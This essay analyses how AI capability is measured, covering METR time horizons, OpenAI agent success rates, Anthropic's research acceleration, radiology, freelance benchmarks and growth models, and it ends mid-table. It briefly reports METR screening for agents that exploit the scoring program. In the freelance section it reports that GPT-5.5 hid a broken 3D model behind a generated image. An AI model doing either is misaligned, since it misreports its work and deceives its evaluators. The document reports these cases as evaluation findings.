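METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Each agent makes six attempts at every task, and METR's staff look for runs in which it exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work.

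METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns the length of a task into a predicted chance of success. One way to write it is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^a}$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and $a$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is $h$. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes 80%.

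According to Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours in spring 2026. Its 80% horizon was about 4 hours. These two points fit a curve with $a=1$, on which the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. On that curve, the model would succeed on 67% of 8-hour tasks and 33% of 32-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, though people often misread it as the time an agent can keep working. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. The 50% is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again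 would help only with the last group.

### Three times a year or ten times a year

If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ in a year. METR's first paper on these horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that they had doubled about every seven months over six years, which is growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. After METR's November 2026 update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, or growth by a factor of ten a year. The last column of the table gives the time needed for a fiftyfold increase, from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour year.

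| Doubling time | Growth in a year | From a week's work to a year's work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to early 2025) | 3.3 times | 40 months |
| 131 days (since 2023, early 2026 estimate) | 6.9 times | 24 months |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 10 times | 20 months |
| 89 days (since 2024, early 2026 estimate) | 17 times | 17 months |

The choice of tasks affects these rates. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in early 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because older models now looked weaker and newer ones stronger. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated how long the others would take.

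Estimates for individual models can be very imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. At tenfold growth a year, that interval covers more than a year of progress. Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability.

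Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further and argues that the measure reveals almost nothing of substance, because the tasks are contrived and the human testers are few and unrepresentative. This is too strong as an objection to the trend. If METR's human times were all ten times too long, correcting them would shrink every model's horizon tenfold but leave the doubling time unchanged. The trend would be distorted if the error grew with the length of the task, though, and METR has the fewest human times for the longest tasks.

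### Tasks that need judgment

METR's update of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tried to address the shortage of long tasks and how tidy the existing tasks were. It added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new evaluations of AI for METR's researchers to score. In another, they had to rate philosophical arguments.

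Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models rated arguments less well than people did. The models had improved at designing evaluations, however. METR described newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier as "clearly below" it. An evaluation could presumably pass a scoring threshold narrowly and still not be one a researcher would want to use.

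These are only a few tasks, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on work of this kind to remain hard to establish. We therefore can't use a longer time horizon on coding tasks to predict when a model will design a good experiment. METR had also found earlier that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

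Models also did poorly on two tests of complete pieces of work. In the CRUX study, agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers rejected them. Rejection is a rough measure, since leading AI conferences also reject most papers written by people, but writing a paper requires choosing a question and interpreting the results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met its standard for an employee.

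Missing answer keys don't explain all of this. In July, METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entries are judged on training time, so results are easy to check. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% improvement. With up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real gains.

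METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. In the contest, it was between $0 and $3,300, and above that people achieved more for the same money. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas usable but found many of them unoriginal. Stronger models have come out since, so the exact amounts are out of date. The test still distinguishes the ability to check a result from the ability to think of something worth checking. People in the contest spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

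### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI published two reports called *Research acceleration*, in September and November 2026, on how its researchers use agents. According to the November report, agents working alone succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from the same report that appear in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

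| Work given to agents | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference, which means running finished models | 25% |

A simple division into verifiable and open-ended tasks doesn't predict this order. Engineers can test inference code automatically, yet it ranks below technical questions, most of whose answers no program can mark, and is last overall. The inference tasks may be harder because they depend on details of OpenAI's own systems that an agent doesn't know, or because they are longer.

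Some of the apparent improvement may come from a change in the tasks agents are given. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference tasks. If monitoring went from a fifth of the requests to three-fifths, overall success would rise from 36% to 57% without any change in the agents. The bias can also hide improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

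OpenAI's method also makes the September figures uncertain. An AI classifier read the records and judged whether each task had succeeded, and *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That probably removed a lot of open-ended work, where success is hard to judge. Over the preceding six months, people had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed, so the September rates describe people and agents together more than agents alone.

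Researchers nonetheless behave as if the agents are very valuable. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at OpenAI's public prices, and had agents running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's people to keep their agents for three months. No one had to act on these answers, and the respondents were not the ones who would lose their jobs.

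People came up with most of the ideas behind OpenAI's models. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers on pretraining, the initial stage of learning from data, credited people with every idea they named as central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one of them credited OpenAI's coding agent Codex with key insights. Another said people had the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training stages and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas. Several staff said agents lack research taste, though one had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long.

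### Nine hours on a benchmark, sixteen minutes at work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam compares benchmark results with company records by the length of task that AI agents can complete with 80% success. He finds that in the company records, OpenAI's agents reach that rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine minutes. The benchmark estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam estimated these benchmark figures for current models from a general index of their capabilities, on which about five points had corresponded to one doubling of task length.

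Naam had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for failures that were not the model's fault, such as those caused by ambiguous or impossible requests or broken tools. He concludes that charts of time horizons are badly misleading about AI's ability to improve AI, and that the gap is widening.

Much of the gap comes from how people measure a task's length. METR times people who are new to a project, as a freelance contractor would be. An employee who knows the code may finish the same task up to ten times faster, by Naam's estimate. If a task that METR lists at two and a half hours takes an OpenAI researcher 15 minutes, the company's records will count it as a 15-minute task. Dividing the gaps by ten leaves factors of about 3.3 and 4.1. If the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 3.3 is about six months of progress, and the full factor of 33 is about 18 months.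 Ten is the top of Naam's range, so the remaining gap is probably larger.

An 80% standard is also especially hard to meet on messy work. Suppose 15% of requests fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as an unclear instruction. To succeed at 80% overall, an agent must then complete 94% of the others. On the curve fitted to Mythos Preview, tasks must be a sixteenth as long as the 50% horizon for a 94% success rate, compared with a quarter as long for an 80% rate. If unavoidable failures reached 20%, even an agent that completed every other request would succeed only 80% of the time. Naam's adjustment should remove some of this effect, but it depends on knowing how often such failures occur.

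His claim about growth is harder to answer. A rough check is possible with OpenAI's rates for the two lengths of task. Treating the bands as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and drawing a logistic curve through each month's pair of figures gives these horizons:

| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

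OpenAI's records show growth not far from METR's trend at 50% success, but very little growth at 80%. On METR's benchmark, the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so the difference would appear only in real work. The 80% estimates are fragile because they describe tasks much shorter than those used to calculate them. If the October rate for long tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 16-minute estimate would become 24 minutes. But Naam also finds slow growth at 80% between June and October, using OpenAI's month-by-month data.

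Google's record covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. OpenAI's covers a few months, but that much data from one company is still a weak basis for a forecast. Anyone who extrapolates METR's curve to predict when AI could do a month of research unsupervised should still explain why reliability at work will catch up with benchmark performance.

### Anthropic's two years of progress in one

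Unlike OpenAI's task records, which cover what agents can do, METR's assessment of Anthropic covers how fast models are improving. From August 12 to October 29, METR had access to internal test scores, data on training and computing, and about 15 interviews with staff. It compared how fast Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, a version of Epoch AI's capability index, rose before and after October 2025. According to Mowshowitz's extracts from the report, the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, progress that previously took a year takes a little over six months.

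Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which, added to the baseline of 1, matches the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI alone.

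There are several reasons to think the acceleration might be smaller:

- The index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, which may have improved more than other abilities.
- Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterwards look fast.
- Naam points out that Anthropic started behind its rivals, and catching up is easier than leading.
- dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum post, redraws the chart as a single jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

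The difference between a jump and a steeper slope matters for forecasting because a jump may not happen again, while a steeper slope could continue. METR's analysis rules out a jump alone, but dprkay's mixture of the two seems to fit about as well. Public results from OpenAI suggest a milder change. According to iXBT, OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. Those periods overlap, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure acceleration either.

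METR also warned that its figure could prove too low if AI takes over more research tasks. It gave little weight to Anthropic's staff polls, which suggested a much greater speed-up, because people answered casually and speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up a company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing.

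Anthropic said it made heavy redactions because the evidence could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment, and METR depends on companies for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of its conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

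The answer has practical consequences for Anthropic. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it plans to have stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of AI used in its own development. In August, it said it had not reached the threshold.

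In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The rise is striking, but it depends on how Anthropic's models rated what counts as leading. People still supervised the work, so "led" does not mean that Claude worked alone. Staff told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

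### Why an agent that fails half the time can speed up research

At first sight, a company can't get much faster by using agents that fail at most afternoon-long tasks. But a researcher can use an unreliable agent profitably if failures are cheap to detect. Suppose a task takes three hours and the researcher needs 20 minutes to describe it and check the result. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task from scratch. The average saving in minutes is

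$$0.46\times 180-20\approx 63$$

With March's success rate of 23%, the saving would have been only 21 minutes. Doubling that rate triples the saving because the time spent on instructions and checking stays the same. If instructions and checking took 90 minutes, delegation would waste time at either rate.

The most important difference between verifiable and open-ended work inside a company is probably how long it takes to detect bad work. A test suite can reject bad code in a few minutes. Someone may have to run the experiments to find out whether a proposed research direction is bad, so a plausible but poor idea is little better than no help. Agents can therefore save a lot of time on coding and monitoring while people still choose the experiments. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

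The results from METR, OpenAI and Anthropic are compatible on this account. METR's horizon measures what agents can do on self-contained tasks. OpenAI's records include work with missing context, vague requests and broken tools. Anthropic's index can rise twice as fast even if neither models nor people have become better at judging research, because it measures work that is easy to check and people still supply much of the judgment.

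Supporters of the substitute view can point out that agents' success on four-to-eight-hour assignments nearly tripled in seven months. Forecasts of automated research in 2027 draw on the same trends. To conclude that agents will replace researchers, supporters must also assume that improvements in judgment will follow those in coding after a fairly short delay. METR's latest results on designing evaluations offer some support for that assumption, but the record is too short to show how long the delay would be.

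The statistical-tool view fits the records of who had the ideas, at least until GPT-6.2 Astra. Codex has now contributed to pretraining ideas, which, on this view, should come from people. One researcher's report of key insights is a small exception, but many more such reports for the next few models would be a serious problem for the view.

The best evidence that the limits lie in the models themselves is the slow growth of reliable performance in OpenAI's records, along with the weak results on judgment. People who think the limits lie outside the models can attribute part of that slow growth to bad instructions and missing context. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania, who considers AI a normal technology, uses Naam's comparison to argue that capability charts can mislead. Companies could test the two explanations by giving agents the same requests again with complete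 instructions and working tools. A sharp rise in success would mean the limit was mostly in the workplace rather than the model, and little change would mean the opposite.

An accounting firm that bought the same agent would probably give it less context and worse instructions at first than an AI company would, so OpenAI's 46% may be an optimistic starting point for similarly difficult work elsewhere.

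## Radiology and freelance projects: replacing tasks and replacing workers

Outside AI companies, the best-known forecast that a machine would replace a profession concerns radiology, the medical specialty that interprets X-rays and other scans. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. Inside Story quotes him as adding that it might take ten.

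The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton had the expertise to predict that AI would take over the diagnostic task, but whether to stop training radiologists also depended on many things outside his expertise.

### Ten years later

AI now does much of what Hinton had in mind. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that help detect abnormalities, measure tumours and pick out urgent scans, and some that suggest diagnoses. One tool saves a Mayo Clinic radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that 1,041 of the 1,357 AI medical devices with US approval are for radiology.

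Radiologists are still in demand. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% in the nine years after the prediction, to 400. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. One hospital's growth and a government projection can't establish how AI affected the whole profession, but they don't fit the claim that radiologists are becoming obsolete.

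There is also a shortage of the technologists who operate the scanners. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, puts it at 600 people in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists don't read the scans, so the shortage is evidence of demand for scans and only indirectly of demand for people to read them.

Hinton has since said that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and was wrong about the timing. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he still thinks he was right about the direction, because AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate.

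### Why the job survived

Good results on test images don't guarantee good results in a hospital with different scanners and patients. The accuracy of the sepsis tools, for example, varied widely between health systems. A radiologist may also catch things that a more accurate AI misses. Assodigitale's *L'IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026) gives a hypothetical case from Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University, in which AI finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists find 90%. Out of 1,000 nodules, the AI misses 50. If the radiologist also finds 90% of those 50, the two together miss five.

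Keeping a radiologist would probably help less than that, because the nodules AI misses are likely to be hard for people too, and Wu warns that people may trust the software too much. The benefit also shrinks as AI improves. If the AI found 99% of the 1,000 nodules, the radiologist could add at most the ten it missed.

Rules and liability would slow adoption even if the software were perfect. René Vidal, a professor of engineering and radiology, told Eadicicco that getting a tool approved can take around eight years, including development and clinical testing. A hospital that let software read scans alone would also have to decide who is liable for a missed tumour. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of slow adoption in medicine.

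Better image reading by AI also does not replace the rest of a radiologist's job, which includes examining patients, writing reports and making diagnoses that draw on more than the image.

Finally, AI can increase the number of scans that someone has to read. Vidal says it can produce high-quality MRI images from fewer measurements, so each scanner can handle more patients in a day.

Some of these causes would last longer than others. Better models could fix the accuracy problem, and regulators could change the rules. Rising demand can offset a partial saving in labour, but it cannot preserve jobs if a machine does all the work.

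### When employment falls and when it grows

Suppose that reading scans takes a third of a radiologist's time and AI cuts reading time in half. The work per scan falls by a sixth. In general, if $s$ is the share of the job that AI affects, $c$ is the cut in time on that share and $D$ is the number of scans compared with before, employment changes by a factor of

$$L = D\,(1-sc)$$

With $s=1/3$ and $c=1/2$, employment stays the same if the number of scans rises by 20%. The table starts with 100 radiologists and shows how many the hospitals would need.

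| What AI does | 10% more scans | 20% more scans | 40% more scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves reading time | 92 | 100 | 117 |
| Does all the reading | 73 | 80 | 93 |
| Halves the time for every task | 55 | 60 | 70 |
| Does the whole job | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The calculation assumes that the rest of the job grows with the number of scans. If the rest is work like teaching and meetings, which doesn't depend on the number of scans, the number of scans has to double to keep all 100 radiologists employed.

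The need for radiologists also depends on how quickly hospitals adopt a tool, because slow adoption gives demand for scans time to grow. If scans increase by 2% a year, they take about nine years to rise by 20%. A tool that reached every hospital at once would therefore reduce the need for radiologists for most of a decade before demand caught up.

### Whole freelance projects

Freelance work allows a more direct test of replacement because clients usually want a finished product rather than an employee. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, including architectural plans, animated videos, 3D models and data analysis. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633, though the median price was $200.

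An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver everything the client ordered. Three evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed scoring checklists, but work could satisfy a checklist and still look unprofessional. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears because nearly every project failed.

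In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mostly on cheap ones. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables and missing parts in 36%, including a video that ran eight seconds instead of the eight minutes requested.

By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Newer models have come out since, so the current figure is probably higher.

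Part of the increase may come from the test conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a limit of $30 per project for the original tests, whereas Fable 5 had $150. The new harness also included a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the money ran out. A business could use the same setup, so the higher score is real, but it overstates how much the models alone improved.

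The Center for AI Safety also found that success did not fall as projects got longer. Agents finished some long coding projects in minutes but failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music. METR's time horizons, which are based mostly on software tasks, therefore can't be used to predict results on these freelance projects.

The center also built an AI judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the score human evaluators gave it. GPT-5.5 had masked the flaws in a malformed 3D model of a bathroom by submitting a good-looking picture from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this. Work like this is hard to score automatically, which also makes it hard to train AI to do.

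### Single pieces of work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on smaller units of work, such as a legal brief, a slide deck or a sales forecast. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks for 44 occupations. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. The published scores cover 220 of the tasks.

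Claude Opus 4.1 did best in 2025. Graders rated its work as good as the expert's or better 47.6% of the time. In updated results, the top model reached roughly 74%.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | A whole freelance project | A single work product |
| Average time for a person | 28.9 hours | About 7 hours |
| Judges | Trained evaluators who know which version is human | Experts who are not told |
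| GPT-5 in 2025 | 1.7% | 39% |
| Best score in 2025 | 2.5% | 47.6% |
| Latest best score | 15.8% | About 74% |

Both tests included GPT-5, so differences between models can't explain the gap. The pass mark can't explain it either, since both tests require the AI's work to be at least as good as a professional's. The length of the work didn't predict failure on the Remote Labor Index, so it doesn't seem to be the explanation.

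The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval includes many documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the Remote Labor Index has far more design, video and 3D modelling. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents being unable to check their own visual work. Freelance projects also often have several parts that must match, and one missing or corrupt file can ruin the whole project.

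Neither test covers a whole job. Both exclude work that requires talking to clients or colleagues, and both supply the necessary information at the start. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their usual length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. *We tried to automate Epoch*, by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), used tasks for which models had to gather context themselves. The best two models each met 65% of the scoring criteria, but a report that meets two-thirds of its requirements may be unusable.

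IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI now has a second version of GDPval with longer assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, but an employer can't tell from that gain how often the work would be good enough.

### The cost of checking

GDPval also shows why a very fast model may save little labour. As with OpenAI's research agents, a professional has to check each result and redo the failures, so the expected time is

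$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's time, $R$ is the time to check its work, $w$ is the chance that the work is good enough and $H$ is the professional's own time. For GPT-5, $M$ was about 4.5 minutes, $R$ was 109, $w$ was 0.39 and $H$ was 404. The total is 360 minutes, a saving of 11%, although the model worked 90 times faster than the professional.

If $w$ rose to 0.74 and nothing else changed, the total would be about 219 minutes. Even if the model never failed, the professional would still need about 114 minutes, or 28% of the original time. People would get faster at checking with practice, but an employer would have to stop having the work checked to remove the worker entirely.

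Many employers will hesitate to do that. Experts who reviewed tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a person rated about 3% of its answers as catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. That is roughly one in 55 of all the tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues' savings estimates leave out the cost of such mistakes.

### A general system might do the rest of the job

People who hold the substitute view can reply that the evidence from radiology covers only narrow tools. Mazeika and colleagues compare such tools with the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did arithmetic for a living but couldn't do the jobs they moved into next. They argue that an AI able to do all of today's remote work would probably have general skills and could also learn whatever new jobs people moved into.

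In the radiology example, this means moving from the first row of the table to the last, where demand no longer matters. The reply is logically sound, so the fact that radiologists still have jobs is not evidence against AGI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects people working with AI to do best for a while, but he told Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, that using AI alone will eventually be more efficient, as happened in chess.

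But the reply also means that supporters need stronger evidence, showing that one system can do all the parts of a job, including those the tests leave out. Hinton's mistake was to infer the fate of a job from one of its tasks, and a forecaster who points to a GDPval score makes the same mistake. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is some evidence of progress toward such a system, but AI still fails to complete more than four-fifths of the projects, even though they are self-contained.

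In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, calls Anthropic's Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, meaning that it is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. When told to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales representatives, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick also notes that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. A radiologist who examines patients would therefore keep part of the job even if Fable could do all the computer work.

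### Employment so far

The clearest losses are in small freelance contracts. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that the data company Vollna analysed more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found fewer postings in 11 of 12 main categories. Writing postings fell by 32% and translation postings by 20%. Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less.

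Most projects in the Remote Labor Index would fall under that limit, yet AI completes few of them to a professional standard. This is partly because AI is better suited to writing and translation than to 3D modelling. But a client may cancel an order even if AI's work falls short of professional quality. Someone who would have paid $100 for a good translation may settle for an adequate one that costs almost nothing. A test that requires AI to match a professional can therefore underestimate the loss of work.

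A small freelance contract is often a single task, so automating that task eliminates the contract, whereas automating one of a radiologist's many tasks changes how the radiologist spends the day.

AI has also created some freelance work. The number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production was 90% higher in early 2026 than a year earlier, while average pay per contract was 13% lower, so total spending rose by about 65%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects. Both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates work, but the finding agrees with the earlier figures.

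Evidence from the wider economy is much weaker. The newsletter coai reports that employers blamed AI for 40% of the job cuts announced in May 2026, when the US economy added 172,000 jobs. Blaming AI may make an employer look better than admitting to falling sales, so the 40% is a poor measure of the share of cuts AI caused. The overall gain rules out a general collapse in employment that month, but particular occupations could still have lost jobs.

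Beginners seem to be losing the most. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, while the whole market fell by 19.1%. Nearly half of the AI-related IT projects required expert experience. As long as employers check AI's work, they will need experienced people. As Wu points out about trainee radiologists, nobody can safely delegate a task without knowing it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes.

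## Economic growth: one calculation under three assumptions

Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy differ even more than forecasts for a single profession. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Other forecasters consider economic growth above 30% a year plausible. Incomes double in 35 years at 2% annual growth, roughly the American rate for the past 150 years, and in less than three years at 30%.

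In most of these forecasts, economists divide all work into tasks, assume how much AI improves each one, and combine the results. They disagree about how many tasks AI will affect and how much the remaining tasks will limit overall growth.

### Acemoglu's three inputs

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses Hulten's theorem, under which a small improvement in one activity raises total productivity by the size of the improvement times the activity's share of the economy. Acemoglu therefore multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect by the share of those tasks worth automating and by the average cost saving.

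According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, Acemoglu starts with a 2023 estimate by Eloundou and colleagues that AI could affect about 20% of tasks. He multiplies this by a 2024 estimate by Svanberg and colleagues that 23% of those tasks would be worth automating, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. He estimates a productivity gain of at most 0.66% over ten years, which implies a cost saving of just over 14% on the automated tasks. He thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn.

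The second input was weak from the start. Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, where a company might have to pay for a system that did only one task. A general model's cost is spread over everything it can do. The first input predates agents that can work alone for hours.

Newer evidence also suggests a larger cost saving than Acemoglu assumed, at least for some office work. At GDPval's latest acceptance rate, a professional who hands work to AI would save about 46% of the time, after checking the output and redoing the failures. Labour makes up roughly two-thirds of costs, so total costs would fall by about 30%. The table uses this figure in Acemoglu's formula, then raises the other two inputs to illustrate their effect.

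| | Tasks AI can affect | Share worth automating | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 14% | 0.66% |
| Larger saving | 20% | 23% | 30% | 1.4% |
| Half worth automating as well | 20% | 50% | 30% | 3% |
| Twice as many tasks as well | 40% | 50% | 30% | 6% |

The last row is about nine times Acemoglu's figure but still adds only 0.6 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel reached a similar 0.7 points in 2024 after questioning some of his choices of data, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

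This formula can't forecast explosive growth, even with better inputs, because it is an approximation for small changes. If AI did all work at no cost, the formula would give a gain of only 100%. It also has no term for AI that speeds up research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* fairly criticizes the paper for claiming to cover AI's whole effect on the economy while leaving out the most important channels.

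### How much the slowest tasks matter

For large changes, the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, and buyers respond by using 0.5% more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 0.5. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because an extra left shoe is useless alone. Two identical brands of petrol are perfect substitutes, with an infinite elasticity.

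The same idea applies to tasks. Suppose AI multiplies output by $x$ on tasks with a combined weight $w$, meaning their share of spending at the start, and the other tasks stay the same. If $\sigma$ is the elasticity, total output rises by a factor of

$$\left[w\,x^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-w)\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, this becomes $x^w$. With perfect substitutes, it is the ordinary average, $wx+(1-w)$.

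Take tasks with 90% of the weight, multiply their output by 100 and keep all workers where they are. At an elasticity of 0.5, total output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.9/100+0.1}\approx 9.2$$

At an elasticity of 1, the factor is $100^{0.9}$, or about 63, and with perfect substitutes it is about 90. The table adds two other elasticities that economists have used in models of AI, along with a much smaller and a much larger improvement.

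| Elasticity | 90% of tasks improve by 10% | 90% of tasks improve 100 times | 90% of tasks improve without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
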